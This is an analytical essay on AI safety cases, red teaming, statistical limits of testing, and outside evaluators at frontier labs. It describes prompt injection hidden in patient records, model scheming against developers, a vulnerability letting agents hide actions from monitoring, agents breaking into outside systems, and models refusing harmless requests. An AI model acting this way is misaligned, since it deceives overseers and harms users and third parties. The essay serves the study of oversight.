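Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases have a history in safety-critical industries. These include aviation and nuclear power, where failures can kill many people and people want to identify them before they happen. In British nuclear power, for example, the operator writes the case and a regulator examines it.

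A safety case starts with a top claim about a particular system in a particular use. The writers divide it into sub-claims that would together make it true, and give evidence for each. They also look for defeaters, which are objections that would make a sub-claim false or its evidence worthless. They must answer each defeater or admit it as a remaining risk.

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which medicines to continue. The model drafts each letter from the patient's record, and a hospital doctor checks and signs it. The hospital knows that 1% of the letters its doctors now write contain a serious medication error. The top claim of its safety argument is that the new system will do no worse on the general medical wards, with a doctor signing every letter. That claim needs at least four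 supports.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Few drafts contain a serious medication error | Pharmacists check drafts made from 2,000 past records | Current records are messier than the ones in the test |
| Doctors catch most of the errors that remain | A trial in which researchers plant errors in drafts | The doctors took more care because they knew about the trial |
| Instructions hidden in a record cannot change a prescription | The red team's report | The testers overlooked a type of attack or used a different set-up |
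| The system stays as safe as it was in testing | Regular checks of signed letters, and a contract that forbids unannounced updates | The supplier changes the model anyway |

Suppose the red team hid instructions in 400 records, and 12 of those instructions changed a prescription. The supplier then added a filter, and in a retest none of the 400 attempts worked. This supports the third sub-claim, but only weakly if the testers reused the same instructions, because the supplier may have built the filter to catch exactly those.

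The red team's report has no bearing on the other three sub-claims, and the case fails if any one of them is false. With the same red-team results, the share of signed letters containing a serious error could be lower or higher than the present 1%, depending on how many errors doctors catch. If 2% of drafts contain a serious error and doctors catch three-quarters of these, the share is 0.5%. If busy doctors catch only a quarter, it is 1.5% and the top claim is false.

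Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, applies similar reasoning to the models themselves. It is concerned with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it asks developers to support four claims before they continue development:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
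- Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it while the company's own staff were using it.
- The developer would detect reasoning aimed at subversion.

Red teaming supports only one of these claims, and the developer needs training records and logs of internal use to support others. The claims also depend on one another. For example, a developer that could not recognise subversive reasoning might find none in testing or in use only because the model hid it well.

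A safety case must also name the system and setting precisely, because a result may not carry over to others. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) had groups of three AI agents play a game that required them to contribute to a shared fund, and varied only the rule for who suffered if the fund fell short. Under a rule that eliminated the richest agent, the game eliminated 9% of agents on average when they ran on Gemini 3 Pro and 58% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Of five rules, this one was the safest for Gemini 3 Pro and the least safe for Claude Haiku 4.5. The game is artificial, but a certificate that the rule was safe for every model would have been badly wrong. Chen's method instead approves rules provisionally for a given model and context, with a statement of remaining risks and a duty to keep monitoring.

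### OpenAI's proposals for training and release

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That autumn, OpenAI proposed its own version of safety cases. Its existing thresholds had a gap, because a model at the High level needed safeguards before deployment, but an agent can do damage while still in training. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, also finds that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several practices for managing them.

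OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Ideally the documents would amount to full safety cases, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

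Much of the guidance concerns evidence that ordinary red teaming would not provide. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes recommendations to review training data by hand, avoid rewarding models that cheat on their tasks, and set limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before work must stop. The recommendations also include storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. Red teams would use models from the training run to attack the sandbox and any service the model could reach.

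The guidelines also cover who decides. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi lists approvals by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, along with written dissents, audits and a statement of residual risk. He would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to stop a run does not rest with one layer of management.

These September guidelines applied to reinforcement learning and did not cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI announced wider requirements in November. Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now link to an approved safety case. A new system called Control Room can also cut off a job's access to the model within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

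OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own employees, and release to outsiders. Before a model moves from one stage to the next, reviewers must judge whether its protections, taken together, are sufficient for what it can do and what it can reach. OpenAI admits that this slows releases. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so the company has some freedom over which ones receive the closest scrutiny.

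This is a considerable improvement on a list of fixed failures, because staff have to make an argument before the work goes ahead. But the requirement is still internal, and OpenAI both writes and approves the case.

### Who writes the rules and who checks the argument

Critics object that a threshold does not bind a developer that can change it. Anthropic removed its promise to pause, and OpenAI's leaders can reject their own advisers' recommendations. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI considered its rulebook out of date and was rewriting it. It is worrying that a developer can change a threshold just as a model reaches it, even if the new threshold is stricter.

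Companies can fairly reply that they wrote the old rules before they knew what the new models would be like. OpenAI was also tightening its controls on agents that August, and it had paused its largest planned training run. A ban on all revision would lock in mistakes. A sensible restriction would let a developer change the rules for the next model but not for one whose results it has already seen.

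OpenAI's other answer is to ask for rules that it cannot change alone. In September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety requirements based on capabilities, and supported California bills on independent assessments and standards for AI auditors. It later proposed thresholds shared by several developers, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going past each threshold. Shared thresholds would also address the fear of losing ground to rivals, which weakened Anthropic's pledge. But the proposal does not set the exact threshold, which is the hardest thing for competitors to agree on.

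Confirmation bias is a danger even when the rules stay fixed. The people who write a safety case usually want to show that the system is safe, so they may look harder for support than for reasons to doubt it. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft is an example. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades.

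The usual remedy is to give someone the job of attacking the argument. OpenAI's written dissents could serve this purpose if staff feel free to write them. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its safety-case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe the freedom to raise concerns and work with outside experts as an essential safety mechanism, and warn that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The public cannot judge the dispute without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. But a dissent procedure will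 not work if employees believe using it is dangerous, even if they are wrong.

Outsiders may be better placed to object. In November OpenAI let in assessors from four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at the company examining the four areas that its claims about subversion cover. Another organisation, Transluce, will see safety-case documents while it assesses OpenAI's alignment tests.

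The assessors' access is limited, however. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objecting that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that few could talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such arrangements and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is a more serious omission for anyone relying on thresholds.

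### Good structure and weak evidence

A safety case can be clear and formally complete but still wrong. For example, someone could claim that "doctors will catch the remaining errors" and cite only a small trial that makes the system look better than it is. Readers may then trust the finished document more than a plain list of failures, although the evidence is no better.

thezvi thinks that OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement if the company followed all of them, but that they still would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He is uneasy about the habit of enumerating risks, presumably because a list can include only the risks somebody has thought of. He also wants developers to record an incident as soon as a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. Otherwise a safety case could cite a reassuring absence of incidents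 that was really a series of near misses.

The comparison with nuclear power can mislead here too. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, called for AI companies to have the kind of redundancy found in nuclear plants and busy airports, where one person's mistake does not lead to disaster (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). A nuclear operator's written safety argument can describe backup systems that engineers understand and have tested separately. An AI developer can copy the form of that argument much more easily than it can build equivalent systems.

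Supporters reply that a written argument makes it easier for critics to find its weak points. A reader of the hospital's case can see that it depends on doctors catching errors and can ask for a better trial, whereas a red-team report alone would not have revealed that dependence. This helps only if someone competent reads the case and has the authority to reject it.

Reviewers also need to agree on what counts as good evidence. OpenAI has suggested that international standards could provide "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Without such definitions, two competent reviewers could read the hospital's red-team report and disagree about whether 400 failed attacks were enough evidence.

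## The case against relying on tests in high-stakes use

Thresholds and safety cases both depend on evidence from tests, and some critics think tests cannot provide enough of it when lives or liberty are at stake. One objection is that red teaming is too vague to be evidence of anything in particular. Another is that no feasible amount of testing can show that failures are as rare as some uses require. Better practice could fix the first problem but not the second. Critics also disagree with developers about what to do in the meantime. Where a failure would be grave or irreversible, the critics want no deployment by default, or a narrower system that somebody can check.

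### A practice without an agreed purpose

Feffer and colleagues studied what developers do when they report red teaming. They searched reports and news stories and chose six exercises: one each on Bing Chat, GPT-4 and DeepMind's Gopher, two on versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They also surveyed 104 research papers, analysed public comments sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and held a workshop with experts.

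The six exercises were all called red teaming but differed widely. One looked for risks to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Two developers mentioned six or seven months of testing before release, but crowdworkers and conference visitors got about 30 to 50 minutes per task. Developers often did not disclose how they had fixed the problems, so outsiders could not tell whether the fixes were enough. All six exercises found harmful behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues doubt that an internal team would ever recommend withholding a model, given its conflict of interest. An outside team might, but it often has no power to enforce its advice.

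The 104 research papers varied just as much. Sixty-nine dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that nobody would accept, such as leaking private data. Feffer and colleagues think that researchers have spent too much effort on the disputed harms, and that attempts to prevent them have made some models refuse harmless requests. Their classification is debatable, since it treats bomb-making instructions as a harm that people may reasonably disagree about.

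Feffer and colleagues' charge of "security theater" is aimed at the use of red teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' worries. They want developers to continue red teaming, which in every case found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They also acknowledge that companies may do more in private than they disclose. The six publicly reported exercises they reviewed, all from 2023 or earlier, cannot show how common the weaknesses were.

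One proposed remedy is a bank of questions to ask before, during and after a red-teaming exercise. Beforehand, testers should state which version of the model they will attack, what safeguards it has, which vulnerability they are looking for and how much risk is acceptable. The questions about the exercise include whether the testers' resources match a real adversary's. Afterwards, someone should record who will see the findings, who must fix the problems and how the fixes will be checked. A hospital could send the list to its AI supplier and use the gaps in the reply to find where the supplier's evidence is weak.

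Some later exercises answer more of these questions. When FAR.AI compared four models, it stated its rule for success and measured its judges' errors. Developers have also become more willing to withhold a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026. But there is still no common standard. Wan and colleagues found that few researchers define harm for themselves and that two automated evaluators can disagree about which model is safer.

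A standards body could probably remove much of this vagueness. But engineers who study software for aircraft and nuclear reactors raise an objection that would still apply even if every red team followed the same excellent rules.

### Why testing cannot show that failures are extremely rare

In the early 1990s, two pairs of researchers reached similar conclusions about software on which lives depend. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Engineers testing one copy of such a system would wait, on average, ten billion hours, or more than a million years, to see it fail. Running ten copies at once would cut the wait to about 114,000 years, and running ten thousand would cut it to about 114 years.

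Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which researchers removed a program's bugs one at a time. The program's chance of failing on any given input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. But if the system received ten inputs a second, the one-in-a-billion requirement would allow a failure on only about three inputs in a quadrillion. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet it, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

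Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), explain why testing and repair improve a program more and more slowly. Testers tend to find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, which leaves the ones that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the old one, and testers can rule that out only by running the program for a long time again. Even after 1,000 hours without a failure, somebody with no other evidence should give only even odds that the program will run another 1,000 hours without one.

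A developer can use several safeguards so that no single one has to be that good, but this helps much less if they tend to miss the same attacks. If two safeguards each miss one attack in a thousand, and their misses are independent, only one attack in a million gets past both. In an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. Similarly, a request in a rare language might get past both a model's refusal training and its filter, especially if the model and the filter were trained on similar data.

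### The argument applied to language models

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, make a related argument about developers who train a model to follow human preferences, red-team it, and then train it again on the failures. The training commonly uses a scoring model like the one Anthropic built from its crowdworkers' choices. Such choices are incomplete and sometimes inconsistent, and the scoring model may generalise from them wrongly. Red teamers look for the resulting failures, but they can try only a small sample of possible inputs. To infer overall safety from that sample, the developer has to assume something about how failures are distributed among untested inputs.

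Together, the two arguments run roughly as follows:

1. Some uses are acceptable only if serious failures are extremely rare.
2. Nobody can establish how rare they are by reading a language model's design, so the evidence has to come mainly from tests.
3. Feasible tests cover too few situations to show that failures are extremely rare.
4. Repairing the failures that testers find leaves rarer ones in place and may add others.
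5. Other evidence, such as a good record with earlier models, is too weak to make up the difference.

If all of this is true, nobody can be confident before deployment that a language model is safe enough for those uses.

Many uses do not need extreme reliability, so the argument does not apply to them. A hospital whose doctors put a serious error in 1% of discharge letters can learn a great deal from testing a system on a few thousand records, and Butler and Finelli's calculations do not count against this. Designers can also require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini mention guidelines for British nuclear power that never assumed safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

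Language models also make large tests easier. Butler and Finelli thought that engineers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system. A developer with enough computing power could run a million copies of a model at once and shorten the ten-billion-hour wait to about 14 months. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that faster computers had made very extensive testing feasible. The main doubt is then whether engineers can trust the test set-up and the procedure that marks answers right or wrong.

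That doubt is serious for language models. FAR.AI's automated judges mistook 2.3% of failed attacks for successes, and at that rate a million harmless answers would produce 23,000 false alarms for people to check. Simulated users may also differ from real ones, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The engineers' calculations also assume that inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker searches for an input that causes a failure and can then use it repeatedly, however rare it was among ordinary requests.

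Repair may work better on models than on ordinary programs. A software patch usually removes one fault, whereas retraining a model on a few failures can improve its answers to many inputs that nobody tried. But retraining can also make those answers worse. Spelda and Stritecky cite a study in which training on fewer than 100 examples broke a model's safeguards, and even harmless examples could weaken them. After retraining a model, a developer therefore cannot assume that earlier test results still hold.

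A good record helps only a little. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all *n* attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight safe releases, a developer could claim only a 90% chance that the ninth will be safe, and even that assumes the new model closely resembles the old ones. Methods of reading a model's internals might one day provide stronger evidence, but they cannot yet.

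Spelda and Stritecky set a very high standard by asking for dependable guarantees. They cite a proof that the general problem of filtering a model's output is undecidable, meaning no procedure can solve it in every case. They also acknowledge evidence that filters make jailbreaks harder. A filter without a guarantee can still prevent a lot of harm, but it cannot justify claiming that a catastrophe will not happen.

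### When the default answer is no

The engineers' argument is only about what people can know before deployment, so critics who oppose deployment also need a principle about how to act in ignorance.

Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argued in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that leading models were approaching their developers' risk thresholds and that people had to learn to refuse releases. They pointed to Google's finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning level for cyberattacks, and to the extra security Anthropic had introduced for Claude Opus 4. They called for thresholds for intolerable risk, with a margin of safety for uncertainty. This margin would help because a model's abilities can grow after release. In one study they cited, a team of agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a benchmark of cyber vulnerabilities. A model that tests just below a limit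 might therefore exceed it once somebody connects several copies.

Their proposal is less absolute than its title suggests. It concerns risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", so a developer could still release a dangerous model if its safeguards were good enough. A presumption against deployment also requires the developer to show that the safeguards are good enough before releasing the model.

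Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, takes a stricter line on military and safety-critical systems. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) starts from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr proposed that nuclear power should not expose anyone to a yearly risk of death above about one in 10,000, which he considered equivalent to the risks people accept in everyday life. He thought engineers in a democracy should calculate the risk and let society decide how much to accept.

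Khlaaf and Myers West object that society has not decided how much risk from AI is acceptable, and that developers have been setting their own limits instead. They accuse developers of "safety revisionism", meaning the use of engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" so loosely that a system appears to meet standards nobody has applied to it.

They also reject average human performance as the standard for safety-critical uses, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. This seems too strict for the hospital, whose patients want fewer medication errors whoever makes them. But averages can hide the risk that one model used in a hundred hospitals will make the same mistake in all of them on the same day, whereas a hundred tired doctors would make different mistakes.

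The case for caution is especially strong in war, where a mistake can kill people who never agreed to take the risk. *Testing the Limits* (2026), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that companies' tests reveal little about how people use AI systems under pressure and within a military hierarchy. Anthropic's Claude is reportedly part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military decision-support product. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that the commercial models in such products may not have been tested enough.

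Better testing would take time, and the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) finds that many armed forces are under pressure to buy and deploy AI faster. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf said that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than she had observed for four Pentagon contracts for general-purpose models, and that the Pentagon had recently halved its office for operational testing. It is reasonable to ask a buyer to wait when it has reduced its ability to test a system that can cause irreversible harm.

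### Narrower systems and mathematical proof

Developers can use narrower, simpler systems instead of waiting. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) starts from the principle that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability has to be explicit about which ones it covers. Such a claim is much easier to make for a narrow system. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety-critical functions into separate, simple subsystems, which engineers can analyse more easily.

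The hospital could let the language model describe the patient's stay while an ordinary program copies the medicines from the prescribing record. If the model had no way to alter that list, a hidden instruction or an invented dose could not change it. Engineers could check the copying program against a specification. The model's text might still mislead the family doctor, for instance by contradicting the list, but the hospital would have taken one dangerous task away from the model.

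A more ambitious proposal, which its supporters call guaranteed safe AI, would extend mathematical proof to powerful AI systems. As David Dalrymple and colleagues described it in 2024, the approach requires a mathematical model of the world in which the system acts, a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system will stay within those limits. Such a proof would cover every situation in the world model, including the ones no tester had thought of.

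Such proofs are far from feasible for today's language models. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that formal verification of life-critical systems is tractable only if engineers design the system to suit it, and developers did not design large language models that way. The other parts of the proof would also be hard to write, because somebody would have to define harm to a patient, or a lawful military target, in mathematical terms.

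Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a correct proof leaves some doubt, because it applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings. If the description is wrong, the real product may still fail. In 1993 they thought that proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. By 2011 the tools had improved, but the two complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. For now, verification is most useful for the ordinary software that surrounds a language model or replaces it.

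### What refusal costs

Supporters of deployment reply that society already depends on things nobody fully understands. Doctors have prescribed effective drugs without knowing exactly how they work, and passengers fly in aircraft even though nobody has shown through testing that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. According to aviation guidance quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence. The guidance set no numerical requirement and relied instead on good development practice and documentation, which the two researchers considered insufficient.

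Complex software can still be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite US telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were by operating many of them.

The examples of aircraft and drugs are a good argument against requiring complete understanding before deployment, but they give less support to deploying an AI system on the basis of red teaming. Aircraft makers have usually changed their designs gradually, and drug companies run trials on the kinds of patients who will take the drug. AI developers replace their models frequently and sell them for a wide range of uses, many of them untested.

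Refusing to deploy a system can also harm people. If the hospital turned down a system that would have halved its medication errors, some patients would suffer preventable injuries, although nobody would trace them to that decision. Electronic flight controls can protect passengers from some pilot errors, and even Littlewood and Strigini did not want to keep computers out of aircraft. They asked only that people weigh such benefits against the limited reliability that anyone can demonstrate. A presumption against deployment is therefore easiest to defend where existing methods work tolerably well and a failure would be catastrophic, and much harder to defend where people are already dying because they have nothing better.

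The usual reply in the defence sector is that rivals will deploy anyway. *Off Target* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, says that China's army has been looking to integrate language models across its command and intelligence systems. Khlaaf and Myers West answer that Starr developed his methods during a nuclear arms race, and that unreliable models would create weaknesses that adversaries could exploit.

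Their point about weaknesses is more persuasive. Starr's limit concerned nuclear power, where too much caution would not lose a country a war. But an army that rushes a model into its command system may make itself easier to deceive, whatever its rival does. The decision is harder when a flawed system still brings a real military advantage, because people could die whether the army uses it or not. When nobody can show that software meets a strict safety requirement, Littlewood and Strigini would accept a less strict one for some systems, provided that people treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk and do not overstate the technical evidence.

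## The case for outside testers and public authority over release

How much risk to accept from an AI system is a political question, but the company developing it usually decides. The developer chooses which harms to look for, picks the testers, sees the results first and decides whether to release the system. Supporters of outside testing think this arrangement is a bigger problem than any weakness in the tests. They want testers who are independent of the developer, and a public authority with the power to act on what those testers find.

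### Who gains and who is exposed

Suppose a release would be worth $100 million to the developer and its customers but would do $150 million of harm to other people. If the law makes the developer pay for only $20 million of that harm, the developer and its customers gain $80 million, while society loses $50 million overall. Even a careful and honest developer that tested the system perfectly and knew all these figures could still have good commercial reasons to release it.

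One remedy is to make developers pay for more of the harm their models cause, which would give them more reason to test thoroughly. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, discussed this in 2025 after a workshop with people from universities, government and industry. It acknowledged that the harm done by a model's output is hard to quantify, and that liability might not make companies more open about their tests. Without that openness, a patient who sued over a chatbot's advice could struggle to prove that the developer had known about the fault.

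The developer also decides what counts as harm. CSET points out that a company's predictions about how its model will affect the world shape which testers it recruits for a red-team exercise and what they try. If the company fails to anticipate a harm, its testers will probably miss it too. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues draw on 26 interviews and observations of three public red-teaming events to ask who gets to define bad behaviour, and whether red teaming protects the public or merely uses it as a resource.

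Singh and colleagues found that people at public red-teaming events could evaluate only systems that companies had already built. By the time a patients' group can test a hospital's chatbot, for example, someone has already decided that a chatbot will answer patients. Singh and colleagues want the public involved earlier. They also want red teams to examine the organisation behind a system, because red teaming in other fields often exposes organisational failings. They still value public events as a way for people to learn how these systems fail. Members of the public may also notice harms that specialists overlook, such as an insulting phrase in a minority language, though few could judge whether instructions for making a nerve agent would work.

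### What testers can find with more access

A tester with only a chat window can show that a product answers some dangerous questions, but often can't tell why it doesn't answer others. CSET suggests that tests of safeguards include a version of the model without them. Suppose the protected model answers 5 of 100 dangerous questions. If the unprotected model answers 90, the safeguards are blocking most of the harmful answers. If it answers only 6, the model mostly lacks the knowledge, and the test shows little about the safeguards.

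Developers have given some outsiders this kind of access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

Outside testers have often received a model only shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks, because a model can do damage while the company is still training it or using it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. Testers who receive only the finished model cannot examine these procedures.

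A pilot review at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is good evidence for this argument. METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They could not have found that one just by questioning a chatbot. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions.

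OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its deployed safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The company received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the two organisations could not disclose what it had removed. The review therefore gave OpenAI much more information than it gave anyone deciding whether to trust the company, though METR and Redwood expected future reviews to be more open.

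Outside testers also need to retest a system after its developer repairs the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside red-teaming campaigns had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that the Institute could not properly test the final configuration. The public therefore had only OpenAI's assurance that the safeguards now worked.

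### Why uninvited testers need legal protection

All these testers had the developer's permission, but many researchers don't have it. Somebody who wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to build a bomb has to ask it, and doing so repeatedly may break the company's terms of use, in which case the company can close their account. Researchers also fear being sued or prosecuted under laws against unauthorised computer access, which legislators wrote with hackers in mind. A developer that controls this permission can choose its critics, even if it never sues anyone.

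Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), borrowing from computer security. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept reports on a broad range of flaws. They would also offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Researchers would use a standard report form so that the company could reproduce the problem and judge its urgency.

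Longpre and colleagues also want a system for passing reports to everyone who may be affected, because a jailbreak found on one company's model often works on others.

Criminals might pose as researchers. The rules could require people to register before testing, stay out of other users' data and report what they find, so someone who wanted to keep a jailbreak secret would gain little by registering. Companies would still have to decide some doubtful cases, and an appeal to an outside body would help researchers whose accounts they wrongly closed.

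### Government previews behind closed doors

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily let the federal government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials had finished the testing framework by the beginning of August but had not published it. Neither the government nor a company has to release the results or disclose whether a review took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but outsiders could not know what standard the reviewers had applied.

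Critics of the secrecy note that governments do not approve medicines or test cars by secret methods. Semafor's Reed Albergotti replies that there is not yet much of a method to hide. He thinks the reviews mainly give the government early notice of what new models can do, including cyberattack and defence abilities that it would want to keep private anyway. This plausibly explains the secrecy, but it weakens the claim that the reviews protect the public, because a government that wants to use a model itself has an interest in the model's success, much as a customer does.

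The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also voluntary, followed in September, after a summer of incidents in which companies' agents had broken into outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies that signed it pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord left the companies to choose those evaluators and negotiate the terms.

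### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had made a more specific promise earlier that month. Both pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company and give them access similar to an employee's.

In October Anthropic began giving such access to METR. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report syndicated by NDTV, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material.

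Most evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Readers therefore have to find out whether an "independent evaluator" can publish freely or needs permission.

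OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describe the organisations' different tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details one of the agreements.

| Organisation | Question | What it may see | Main limits |
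|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Agreed models, including unreleased ones, with training data, code and monitoring records | OpenAI can withhold information and request redactions, including of evidence |
| METR | How did a model misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Versions of the model from that run, records of its actions, and monitoring records | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
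| Transluce | Are OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour good enough? | A handful of models, their written reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts | Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training? | Internal models and systems | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

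Some of the terms protect the evaluators. OpenAI cannot withhold information from Apollo Research, or request a redaction, simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks and will publish which requests OpenAI refused, so readers will at least be able to see where the evidence has gaps. Transluce also keeps editorial control of its report, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

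Other terms make it easier for OpenAI to keep bad news private. Apollo Research may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, it must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reported. This would probably make an employee hesitate to raise a concern about a manager. According to thezvi, Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. Apollo Research may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

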